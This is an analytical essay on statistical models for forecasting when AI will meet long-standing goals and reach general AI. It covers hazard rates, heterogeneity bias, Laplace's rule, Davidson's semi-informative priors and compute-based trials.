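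A defender of premise 3 can concede that benchmarks don't show how high the yearly rate is for general AI and still claim that they show how it changes. If better tools multiply the rate for every goal by the same factor, benchmarks can reveal that factor even though general AI is much harder than any benchmark. But records of narrower goals can't confirm that the factor is the same for general AI.

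Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because they only support replacing an old rate with a recent one, which may itself be constant. A rate that varies over the years of the forecast requires another premise, that the rate is still changing and will keep changing until the forecast's end date. Most of the disagreement between forecasts is about this premise, which has the least evidence.

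### Four models of the rate

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies waiting times, defines the rate at a given moment as the chance that an event that hasn't yet happened will happen in the next short stretch of time, divided by the length of that stretch. If the rates over T years sum to H, the chance of the event within those years is 1 − e^(−H). When the rate is small, the chance in a single year is almost equal to it.

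| Model | Rate of an open goal | Chance of meeting it within T years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | r | 1 − e^(−rT) |
| Jump | a before 2012, b afterwards | 1 − e^(−bT), counting from any date after 2012 |
| Growth | r × 2^(t/D), t years from now | 1 − exp[−r(D/ln 2)(2^(T/D) − 1)] |
| Unequal | rᵢ, fixed for each goal i | average of 1 − e^(−rᵢT) over the goals |

If the yearly rate r is constant, systems should meet the first fifth of a cohort in about a third of the time they take to meet half (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32), whatever the value of r. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applied the same rule to AI agents, assuming that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. Tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time should then be about a third as long as tasks it completes half the time.

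The jump model is the simplest model in which the rate is constant within periods but differs between them. *Models with time-varying predictors for meningitis in Navrongo, Ghana* (2015) uses this kind of model for disease cases over the year, partly because it works for a population whose size changes. The number of open AI goals also changes, and counting in goal-years, as for Reddy's and Gray's lists, accounts for that.

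In the growth model, the rate doubles every D years. If r is 2% and D is 10, a goal still open in twenty years will have a rate of 8%. In the unequal model, each goal keeps its own rate for as long as it is open, but the average rate of a group of such goals changes a great deal.

### Why a pooled rate falls as goals age

Easy benchmarks saturate early and leave mostly hard ones behind. Such sorting among goals of any kind makes the pooled rate fall with age even if no goal's own rate has changed. In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) give an example in which four-fifths of the cases have a constant rate of 6% a year and the rest a constant rate of 1%.

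| Age in years | Share of open cases in the 6% group | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5.0% |
| 25 | 53% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 25% | 2.2% |
| 75 | 9% | 1.4% |

A forecaster who saw only the last column would conclude that progress had slowed to less than a third of its former pace. Vaupel and Yashin compare this to the search for oil. Finding a given amount took more and more drilling over the last century, but geologists may have been improving the whole time, because the biggest and easiest fields were probably found first.

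The same effect can hide a real speed-up in AI. In an invented example, 100 goals are posed in 2002, half with a yearly rate of 20% and half with a rate of 2%, and deep learning doubles every rate in 2012. From 2002 to 2012, systems meet about 52 goals in 669 goal-years, a pooled rate of 7.8%. From 2012 to 2022, they meet about 20 in 354 goal-years, a pooled rate of 5.7%. The pooled rate falls by about a quarter even though the rate for each goal doubles, because only about seven of the 50 easier goals were left in 2012.

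Unfinished cases and nearer goals exaggerate a speed-up, but unequal difficulty understates one, even when cohorts are compared at the same age. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* describes a hypothetical trial in which half the patients carry an undiscovered gene. Without treatment, the death rate is 0.5 for carriers and 0.1 for everyone else, and the treatment halves both. If deaths stand for met goals and the rates are yearly, the untreated patients correspond to a recent cohort and the treated patients to an older one, and each goal in the recent cohort has twice the rate of its counterpart. The recent cohort's pooled rate is twice as high at first but only 1.4 times as high five years after posing, because by then the recent cohort has met more of its easy goals.

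A flat pooled rate is ambiguous too. If individual rates are spread around their average according to a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative, with variance v, and each goal's rate is constant, the pooled rate at age x is

μ / (1 + vμx),

where μ is the average rate at the start. *Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2017), a set of teaching notes on population statistics, also runs this calculation backwards. A pooled rate that stays at μ could come from goals whose own rates grow as e^(vμx). With μ at 10% a year and v equal to 1, each goal's rate would be doubling every seven years while the average stayed level.

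Data with only one outcome per item can't distinguish these possibilities. Ord, who had proposed a constant failure rate for AI agents, later concluded that the rate falls as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of tasks with unequal failure rates can produce the same curve even if each task's rate is constant or rising. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant failure rate on every task, a standard fit returned a shape parameter of 0.53, where 1 means a constant rate and anything lower means a falling one.

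Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. If tasks differ a lot in difficulty, two runs of the same task will usually end the same way. An AI goal can't be rerun like this, because it can be met for the first time only once. The nearest substitute is to sort goals by kind (board games, language tests, open problems) before looking at the outcomes, and estimate a rate for each kind. Goals also need to be sorted by age. Akhtar and colleagues call age an important confounder when comparing groups of benchmarks, and trust a comparison more when the groups are of similar age.

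### Choosing between the models

The standard way to compare the models is by likelihood, the probability of what actually happened under each model. If systems met d goals in Y goal-years at a constant rate r, the logarithm of the likelihood is d × ln r − rY, which is highest when r = d/Y. A model with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits better, so the comparison needs a penalty for extra numbers. A common penalty, proposed by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, divides the likelihood by about 2.7 for each one.

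For Reddy's and Gray's goals, the table shows how many times more likely the record is under each model than under a constant yearly rate of 3.2%. It uses the generous verdicts on which goals systems have met.

| Model | Fitted rate | Likelihood relative to constant | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in 2012 | 1.2%, then 7.1% | 18 | 6 |
| Jump in 2016 | 1.0%, then 11.3% | 210 | 28 |
| Smooth growth | 3.1% in 2012, doubling every six years | 50 | 19 |

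All three fit clearly better than a constant rate. The unequal model doesn't appear because it only allows the rate to fall with age. The rate rose here, so that model's best fit is the same as the constant model's.

The jump in 2016 fits best only because its date was chosen from the data. Systems met none of these goals between 2005 and 2016, so placing the break at the end of that gap makes the contrast as large as possible.

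A break at the start of 2012 gives a p-value (the chance of a contrast at least this large if the rate had never changed) of 1.7%, and moving the break to 2016 lowers it to 0.1%. Trying ten independent break dates, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would give a 40% risk of at least one false alarm. Tests of neighbouring years share most of their data, so the real risk is lower, but still well above 5%.

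The year 2012 is a better candidate than most for when the rate changed, because the date comes from an image-recognition contest rather than from a list of intervals. But people remember that contest as a turning point partly because of the goals that deep learning met afterwards. A clean test would fix the date first and then use goals that played no part in choosing it.

After the penalty, the growth model and the 2016 jump are too close to separate, but they give very different forecasts. The growth rate is also uncertain, because the same eight goals are compatible with doubling times from about three to twenty years. Some of the rise may also be due to the goals being older after 2012.

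Detecting even a simple doubling of the rate takes many more goals. Suppose the periods before and after the change contain equal numbers of goal-years, and systems meet d₁ goals in the first period and d₂ in the second. The logarithm of the ratio of the two rates has a standard error of √(1/d₁ + 1/d₂). For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual 5% level, ln 2 must be 2.8 times that error. This requires about 25 met goals before the change and 49 after, or 74 in all.

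That is a minimum because it assumes successes are independent. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) makes the general point that when events vary more than they would in a simple random process, the waiting time calculated from that process is always too short. AI systems meet goals in clusters, as when reasoning models met several within a few months. If systems met goals in independent batches of three, the test would need about 220.

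Telling a past jump from continuing growth would take a similar number of goals, all from after 2012. The collection by Ott and colleagues has enough, with 1,935 benchmarks that have results from three or more dates, but its data end in 2021 and it doesn't record whether systems had actually solved each benchmark. For the most recent years, the best evidence is Epoch AI's index, which sped up around April 2024 and has risen in a straight line since September 2024. That looks more like a jump that has ended than continuing growth.

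### A forecast under constant and growing rates

The choice between a constant and a growing rate matters most for distant goals. Davidson's central estimate for general AI, after 64 years without success, is a chance of 1 in 364 a year. Over the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, a constant rate gives

1 − (363/364)¹⁶ = 4.3%.

If the rate instead starts at the same level and doubles every five years, it is 9.2 times as high by the end of 2036, or about 1 in 40 a year. The growth formula, with r = 1/364, D = 5 and T = 16, gives a sum of rates of 0.162 and a chance of 15.0%.

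The gap between the two forecasts widens over longer periods. The chance of general AI reaches 50% after about 252 years at the constant rate and after about 26 years at the growing rate. In the growth model, half of the 16-year total comes from the last four and a half years, when the forecast depends most on the doubling having continued.

| What the rate does from 2021 | Chance of general AI by the end of 2036 |
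|---|---|
| Stays at 1 in 364 | 4% |
| Doubles in five years, then halves every five | 5% |
| Doubles in five years, then stays level | 8% |
| Doubles every five years throughout | 15% |
| Doubles every three years throughout | 37% |

In Davidson's basic model, the yearly chance of achieving general AI falls slightly with each failure, from 1 in 364 to 1 in 365 and so on, which gives a 4.2% chance by 2036. The yearly chance falls for the same reason as a pooled rate does. Davidson doesn't know how hard general AI is, so he gives some weight to many possible constant rates, and each year without success shifts weight towards the lower ones.

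He admits that a constant underlying chance is unrealistic, and he tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In those models the yearly chance starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades their results were within a factor of two of his basic model's, because the number of remaining steps is uncertain in them.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of forecasting methods, reports that Davidson's approach generally gives later dates than models built from technical trends. It describes the approach as useful mainly as a check on those models, since they may share the same errors.

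### Grounds for projecting the growth forward

A past rise in the yearly rate is a reason to expect further rises only if its cause will continue. Forecasters therefore need a measurable cause, some evidence that the rate follows it, and a forecast of the cause itself.

The most plausible candidates are compute and research effort. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article that the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, estimates that the total compute available for AI is tripling every year. The compute that algorithms need to reach a given performance also falls about tenfold every two years. The article's author expects these trends to last until at least 2028, and thinks AI could then speed up AI research enough to sustain them. He puts the chance of general AI by 2035 above 50%, far higher than any figure in the table, because he counts evidence about how close current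 systems are to it. Davidson deliberately left that evidence out.

Extrapolating from a slow period has misled forecasters before. *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) put the chance of general AI within ten years at no more than 1–2%. It argued mainly that nothing comparable to AlphaGo had appeared in the two years since AlphaGo's victory, and that there was no reason to expect a sharp acceleration. A commenter answered that compute had been growing about tenfold a year since 2012. The forecast runs to late 2028, so it hasn't failed, but the lull it relied on ended soon after the essay was published.

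The essay also objected to assigning 10% to general AI out of ignorance. Someone who also assigned 10% to a nuclear catastrophe, a financial collapse and enough other upheavals would be nearly certain that at least one of them would happen within ten years. A guessed growth rate has the same problem. The record allows many doubling times, and choosing five years because it sounds moderate is no better than choosing 10%.

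### Why the rate could stop rising

In the same article that makes the case for growth, 80,000 Hours expects it to slow. According to the article, AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced chip production, so they can't keep increasing their share for long. If the one company that makes the necessary lithography machines reaches its limit, chip output might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips becoming 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow by about 50% a year, down from threefold or more.

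We can include this in the forecast by assuming that the rate depends only on compute. If compute triples every year, it grows 243-fold in five years, the time the rate takes to double in the example. If compute grows 50% a year, the same increase, and so the doubling, takes thirteen and a half years. If the slowdown begins in 2029, the chance of general AI by the end of 2036 drops from 15% to about 12%. The difference grows with every later year.

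The yearly rate could also fall. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI able to contribute to AI research hasn't arrived by 2028–2032, the annual chance of discovering it decreases substantially. It reasons that discoveries are most likely while compute and the research workforce are growing fastest, and that each discovery makes the next one harder. In this forecast, the rate rises and then falls, so it is neither constant nor steadily doubling.

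### From narrow goals to general AI

Fast progress on benchmarks implies fast progress toward general AI only if benchmarks measure the skills AI still needs to become general. Some evidence supports this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* finds that scores on very different tests rose together across 39 models and 14 benchmarks, which could come from a single underlying ability. But scores that improve over time will rise together whether or not they share a cause. The study also has scores for only 42% of the combinations of model and benchmark, and the benchmarks that can still distinguish models keep changing.

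The strongest reason for doubt is that every goal in the record can be checked, and checkable tasks are also the easiest to train on. Reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, rewards a model when it gets a checkable answer right. 80,000 Hours presents the sceptics' case that AI may become superhuman at such tasks while remaining poor at work that is ill-defined, takes a long time and depends on a lot of context. If coding is half of a software engineer's job, making it ten times as fast less than doubles the engineer's total output (1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8).

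The article replies that skills do spill over. OpenAI's o1 improved at legal reasoning although nobody seems to have trained it specifically for that, and AI can grade work that has no single right answer. Progress on messy tasks may therefore be fast but start from a lower level. Benchmarks would then be misleading about how high the rate is but roughly right about how it is changing.

General AI differs from a benchmark because it requires success on many kinds of work at once. Suppose it consisted of ten separate abilities, each with the recent benchmark rate of 32% a year. If the rates stayed constant, one ability would take about three years on average, and all ten would take about nine. If one of the ten had a rate of 2% instead, the average wait for all ten would be at least fifty years, however quickly systems acquired the other nine.

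## Counting effort in researchers or compute instead of years

A forecaster can account for research effort or compute by assigning a chance of success to each unit of it instead of to each year. Suppose every 1,000 researcher-years have a 1% chance of meeting some goal. A field of 1,000 people then has a 1% chance each year. If the field grows to 5,000 people, its yearly chance rises to almost 5%, even though the chance per researcher-year stays the same.

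A unit of effort measured in researchers or compute is called a trial. The fullest treatment of trials is Open Philanthropy's 2021 report on general AI, in which Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person learns only how many researchers and how much compute the field used, and that nobody has built general AI yet. Davidson then considers what chance of success this person should expect.

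### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of N days. He began by treating every daily chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updated after each observation. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2), as if we had already seen one success and one failure before the first trial. For a goal that n attempts have failed to meet, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2).

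Researchers usually date the start of AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By the end of 2020 they had failed to build general AI for 64 years, so the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for 2021, 1/67 for 2022 if 2021 fails, and so on. Over the 16 years to the end of 2036 the fractions cancel:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

which leaves a 20% chance of success.

Davidson rejects this figure because the rule's estimate for 1957 is far too high, which leaves its estimate too high even after 64 failures. With no trials yet, the rule implies that the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of general AI within a year and 91% within ten. The result also depends on the length of a trial. Using months instead of years raises the ten-year chance to 99%, although nothing about AI has changed.

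### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's approach but lets the forecaster choose four inputs: the chance on the first trial, the number of virtual successes, the start date and the definition of a trial. If the first-trial probability is 1/m, v is the number of virtual successes and n trials have failed, the chance on the next trial is

1 / (m + n/v).

Laplace's rule has m = 2 and v = 1. Davidson's central choice is m = 300 and v = 1, with one trial a year since 1956. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + 64), or 1 in 364. The chance that all of the next 16 years fail is 363/379, which leaves a 4.2% chance of general AI by the end of 2036.

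The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, a hundred failures lower it to 1/200 with one virtual success, to 1/1,100 with a tenth of one, and to 1/110 with ten. Davidson thinks the drop to 1/1,100 is much too large and the drop to 1/110 much too small. He prefers between half a virtual success and one. Choosing half lowers the 4.2% only to 3.6%.

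The start date also matters little when the first-trial probability is this low. Counting from 2000, about when a machine with roughly the computing power of a brain could first be bought for $1 billion, gives 4.8%. Counting from 5000 BC gives 0.2% if an ancient year counts as much as a modern one. When Davidson weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 amount to only 139 to 220 trials, and the estimate is about 3%.

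The first-trial probability matters most. A value of 1/1,000 gives a 1.5% chance of general AI by 2036, and 1/50 gives 12%. A supplement called *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* estimates the value from past successes, such as going from not knowing about the strong nuclear force to building the atom bomb in 15 years. These successes took 78 years on average, which suggests a value between 1/100 and 1/50. The supplement uses a conservative estimate of 1/300, partly because the list omits failures and partly because general AI may be unusually ambitious. This implies a 25% chance within the first century of trying.

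Lists of famous AI goals have the same defect, and Davidson's correction for it, dividing the estimate by three, is a guess. He also sets an upper limit from the rarity of technologies that transform society. He counts only two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and assumes that such changes are likelier when technology is improving faster. This gives a yearly chance of between 1/130 and 1/40 for 1957, which general AI should not exceed because it is only one such technology. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer of the report, stresses that the choice of past cases greatly affects the result.

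### Trials that grow with the field

When measuring effort in researchers, Davidson prefers to define a trial as a 1% increase in a field's total researcher-years so far. A field with 1,000 researcher-years needs ten more for a trial, and a field with 100,000 needs 1,000 more.

He justifies this with a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If A is the level of technology and L the number of researchers, A improves at the rate

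dA/dt = δ L A^φ,

where δ is a constant, and φ is positive if past progress makes new progress easier and negative if it makes it harder. As long as φ is below 1, A is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total number of researcher-years. With φ = 0.5, for example, A is proportional to R², so 1% more research always improves technology by 2.01%, however large the field is. If each 1% improvement in technology is equally likely to bring general AI, each 1% rise in total research is too.

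Under this definition, if research grows by the same percentage every year, the number of trials per year stays constant, and so does the yearly rate, apart from a slow decline as failures accumulate. The rate rises only when growth speeds up. In the example of a 1% chance for every 1,000 researcher-years, by contrast, any growth raises the rate.

Davidson rejects trials that each represent a fixed amount of effort because they produce implausible forecasts. If the field grew exponentially, the chance of success would be concentrated in a few decades, making general AI far more likely to arrive after 50 years than after 30 or 70. If that growth never stopped, even a million years of failure wouldn't make the forecaster less confident of success in the next year, because the growing number of trials per year would offset each trial's falling chance of success.

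### The results for researchers and compute

To keep the old first-trial probability, Davidson counts 4.3% growth in research effort as one trial, equivalent to one calendar year. The number of researchers in the United States grew at about that rate each year between 1930 and 2014. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers rose by about 11% a year over the two decades to 2019. That amounts to 2.5 trials a year, or about 159 by 2020 and another 40 by 2036. The chance of success in those 40 trials is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. Growth 2.5 times as fast less than doubles the estimate because it also increases the number of past failures.

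For compute, a trial is a 1% rise in the largest amount used to develop any single AI system. To convert compute into research, Davidson uses an OpenAI finding that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given ImageNet score by a factor of 44 in seven years. Total AI research roughly doubled in that time, and a factor of 44 is about five and a half doublings, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. The chance by 2036 is then 7% if spending on the largest training run reaches $100 million, and 13% if it reaches $100 billion.

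His central figure for compute is higher, at 15%, because he averages this method with three others based on the brain. Using his colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, he calculates that running a brain for two weeks takes about 10²¹ operations and thirty years of learning takes 10²⁴. Another colleague, Ajeya Cotra, estimates that all of evolution took 10⁴¹. Two of the methods start counting at 10²¹, a level AI systems had passed only recently, so they leave out nearly all the earlier failures and give 18% and 22%. The 15% is therefore partly a result of this late start, as well as of the growth of compute.

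The table shows Davidson's results for 2036. The high estimates combine a first-trial probability of 1/100 with fast growth in researchers or compute.

| Trial | Central estimate | High estimate | High estimate, late start (about 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 15% | 22% | 28% |

A start date of 2000 would make more difference in the last column than in the first, because 64 years of failure greatly lowers the estimate of a forecaster who expected early success, and the late start removes most of that reduction. With the central inputs, it raises the estimate for researchers only from 8% to 10%. Davidson combines the three kinds of trial into an overall estimate of 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%, after giving a 10% initial weight to the possibility that general AI can't be built at all.

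### Faster growth in compute

When compute grows by a factor g each year, the number of 1% rises in a year is ln g / ln 1.01. If each rise counts as one trial, growth of 1.5 times a year gives about 41 trials a year, and growth of 5 times gives about 162. If the chance of meeting a goal on each trial stays the same, the faster growth makes the yearly rate about four times as high, so a rate of 2% would become nearly 8%.

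These two growth rates are close to the actual rates before and after 2012. By Davidson's figures, the number of operations a dollar could buy rose by eleven orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, or by a factor of about 1.5 a year. From 2012 to 2018, spending on the largest training runs also rose more than tenfold every two years. Together with cheaper computing, this increased the compute used in those runs by a factor of about 4.7 a year.

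The earlier rate is a minimum, since spending must have risen somewhat before 2012 too. Davidson assumes that the largest AI project used $1 of compute in 1956, and estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost $4.6 million. If spending rose at least a thousandfold from 2012 to 2018, compute grew at most about 1.7-fold a year in the other years between 1956 and 2020, or 54 trials a year.

So a constant chance of success per trial would have raised the yearly rate of success three- or fourfold after 2012. On the lists of goals that Reddy and Gray fixed in advance, the rate rose about sixfold. If the yearly rate had stayed constant, six or more of the eight successes would fall after 2012 only about 2% of the time. But the later period contains between 60% and 67% of all compute trials, so with a constant chance per trial, six or more would fall in it between a third and a half of the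 time.

These goals therefore give no reason to think that the chance per unit of compute changed in 2012, but eight goals are too few to rule out a large change. The largest training run is a poor measure of the effort behind some of the goals. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov by searching through moves, and nobody trained it on the scale of a modern language model.

Counting researchers may not explain any of the rise. If AI research grew by a steady 11% a year, the number of trials per year was the same before and after 2012. But sources differ on whether growth sped up sharply after 2012 or slowed down. Davidson cites figures showing that attendance at the largest conferences grew by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018, while another count of AI publications grew by only 3% a year over its last ten years, compared with 9% since 1980.

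### The forecast for 2036 against events

Within five years of Davidson's forecast, the largest training runs had nearly reached the compute that his conservative case implied for 2036. He assumed that compute would become 100 times cheaper by 2036 and, in the conservative case, that spending on the largest run would rise about 22-fold to $100 million. Starting from the roughly 3 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3, that implies a run of about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2036. By September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10²⁶.

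This is growth of about 4.4 times a year from GPT-3, or 149 trials a year. About 97% of the trials that the conservative case allowed for 16 years took place in the first five. The aggressive case, in which spending reaches $100 billion, implies a run of about 6.5 × 10²⁹ operations. At the same pace, that run would happen in 2030. Even if compute only tripled each year until 2029 and then grew by 50% a year, as in the slowdown that 80,000 Hours describes for total AI compute, the largest run would reach about 5 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2036.

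So events have been closer to the aggressive case, for which the original estimate was 13%. But those extra trials have also failed. Davidson's method of matching compute to calendar years counts each doubling of compute as about 3.3 trials, so the growth from GPT-3 to 5 × 10²⁶ operations adds about 35 failures to the 193 or so before it. If nobody has built general AI by then, the chance of success between that point and 6.5 × 10²⁹ operations is about 34/(299 + 228 + 34), or 6%.

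Fast growth still makes the yearly rate much higher than it would be if each calendar year counted as one trial. With growth of 4.4 times a year, there are about seven of these trials each year, and the yearly rate is about 1.3% instead of 0.27%. The forecast for a date such as 2036 can therefore fall as time passes without success, even while the yearly rate is well above its earlier level. Davidson reports a similar effect in his overall estimate, which drops from 8% to 4.6% if general AI is ruled out until the end of 2025.

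### Whether the first trial means anything

Nobody could have built general AI in 1957, so it seems odd to give that first year a 1 in 300 chance, and odder to treat it as the most likely year. Davidson's remedies include starting the count later, for instance in 1966, when researchers might first have had a chance, and requiring several separate achievements. If the chance of success in the first hundred years stays at 25%, requiring two achievements raises the estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%.

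Davidson's more basic reply is that the trials are unnecessary. A forecaster can instead assign probabilities directly to the amounts of effort that general AI might need. A first-trial probability of 1/300 then means only that the median estimate of the effort required is 299 years, and he argues that any reasonable curve with the same median that is equally open to revision would give an answer within a factor of two.

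This reply seems right about the mathematics, but it holds only if we know nothing about what is still missing. The models with several achievements allow that only one may remain. If we knew that more than one independent achievement remained, the estimate would fall steeply. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of completing all the remaining achievements by 2036 is 20% if there is one, 4% if there are two and 0.8% if there are three. Davidson can't say which figure applies, because he leaves out evidence about what remains.

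### Whether equal percentage rises deserve equal chances

Increasing compute spending on the largest run from $1 to $1.01 in 1956 counts as much as a 1% increase today, which costs millions of times more. Davidson defends this on the grounds that we don't know even the order of magnitude of the effort general AI requires. If it could take anywhere from 10²⁵ to 10³⁵ operations, we have little reason to think any one doubling in that range is more likely to succeed than another.

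The assumption makes the forecast hard to refute. In one of the brain-based methods, Davidson supposes a 50% chance that general AI would arrive by the time a training run used 10²⁴ operations. The largest run has since used 500 times as many. But counting percentage increases in compute from 1956, the chance of arrival by 5 × 10²⁶ operations was only 53%, so the failure to arrive during that 500-fold increase is barely surprising.

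The defence also fails when a forecaster knows the rough range in which success must come. Suppose general AI almost certainly requires between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ operations, and each of the twenty tenfold steps in that range is equally likely to succeed. Each failure leaves fewer steps, so the chance that the next one succeeds rises. Davidson tried this version, setting aside a 20% chance that even 10⁴¹ operations wouldn't be enough. It gives a 15% chance of general AI by 2036 with conservative spending and 29% with aggressive spending, more than any of his other methods for compute.

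Most goals in the record are of this second kind. Chess programs' ratings rose steadily as hardware got faster, so anyone could see them approaching the champion's. The chance of beating him was close to zero for most of the hardware doublings and high for the last few. Assuming a constant chance of success per trial makes more sense for goals whose distance nobody can measure, which may include general AI, than for a benchmark with a known target score.

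### Growth that cannot last

Neither researchers nor compute can keep growing at recent rates. About 22,400 people published AI research in 2019, according to a count that Davidson cites. If their number grew by 11% a year, it would equal today's world population in about 120 years.

When the number of researchers stops growing, trials come less and less often. A field whose past work equals twenty years of its present staff's output adds 5% to the total each year, or about five trials. After another eighty years with the same staff, it adds 1%, or one trial. Davidson accepts this and assumes slower growth in his longer forecasts. His *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of the framework, assumes that after 2036 the number of researchers grows at only 4.3% a year, spending on the largest run stays at $1 billion, and the cost of compute halves every two and a half years. Compute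 would then grow by 32% a year, giving 28 trials a year instead of the recent 149. He puts the overall chance of general AI by 2100 at 20%.

On this account, the high yearly rate of the 2010s and 2020s is temporary. A forecaster who assumes the rate will stay constant after the investment boom ends would overestimate the chance of meeting a goal by a distant date, and one who assumes it will keep rising as it has would overestimate that chance by much more.

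### Telling more effort from a change in 2012

The chance of success per unit of effort may have stayed the same throughout, with faster growth in compute raising the yearly rate of success. Or deep learning may have made each unit of effort more likely to succeed. To tell which, researchers would need to know how much effort went into each past goal while it was open. They could then divide the number of goals met by the total effort, separately for the periods before and after 2012. If the chance per unit of effort was constant, the two ratios should be the same.

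The most useful goals for telling whether effort or method shortened the intervals would be those where the two changed at different times. Chess had decades of faster hardware without deep learning. Folding laundry has stayed difficult for robots despite deep learning, so it would help to know whether developers also used far less compute on it than on language. If goals that attracted a lot of compute were met faster after 2012 but goals in neglected areas were not, effort would be the likelier explanation. The change of method would be likelier if both groups were met faster.

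Success also attracts effort, which complicates the comparison. Davidson notes that a $100 billion training run is plausible only if earlier investment has shown promising and profitable results. Companies will therefore spend most on goals that already look close, and those goals would be met at a high rate even if the extra spending did nothing. For ARC-AGI-1, it is also hard to separate the effects of the $1 million prize and the first reasoning models, which arrived within months of each other, shortly before a system passed the target.

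This kind of comparison would also need many goals. Suppose deep learning made each trial 1.5 times as likely to succeed, and the periods before and after 2012 contained equal numbers of trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 80 goals met before 2012 and 119 met after.

Davidson suggests research that would add cases. Historians could list the inventions that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century and check whether his method would have given well-calibrated forecasts for them. Others could collect the central aims of many scientific fields, including those that failed, and record how many researcher-years each took. He also proposes a trial that combines labour and compute, which would avoid choosing between them.

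The expected slowdown in compute growth would provide a better test, because it would reverse the change around 2012. If compute for the largest runs grows by only 50% a year after 2029, the number of trials will fall back to 41 a year, about its level before 2012. If each 1% rise in compute brings the same chance of meeting a goal, the yearly rate for goals of similar difficulty should then drop by roughly three-quarters from its recent level. If deep learning permanently improved the chance per unit of effort, some of the gain should remain. Researchers could prepare now by fixing a list of several hundred unmet goals and recording the effort that goes into each one, including those nobody expects to meet soon.
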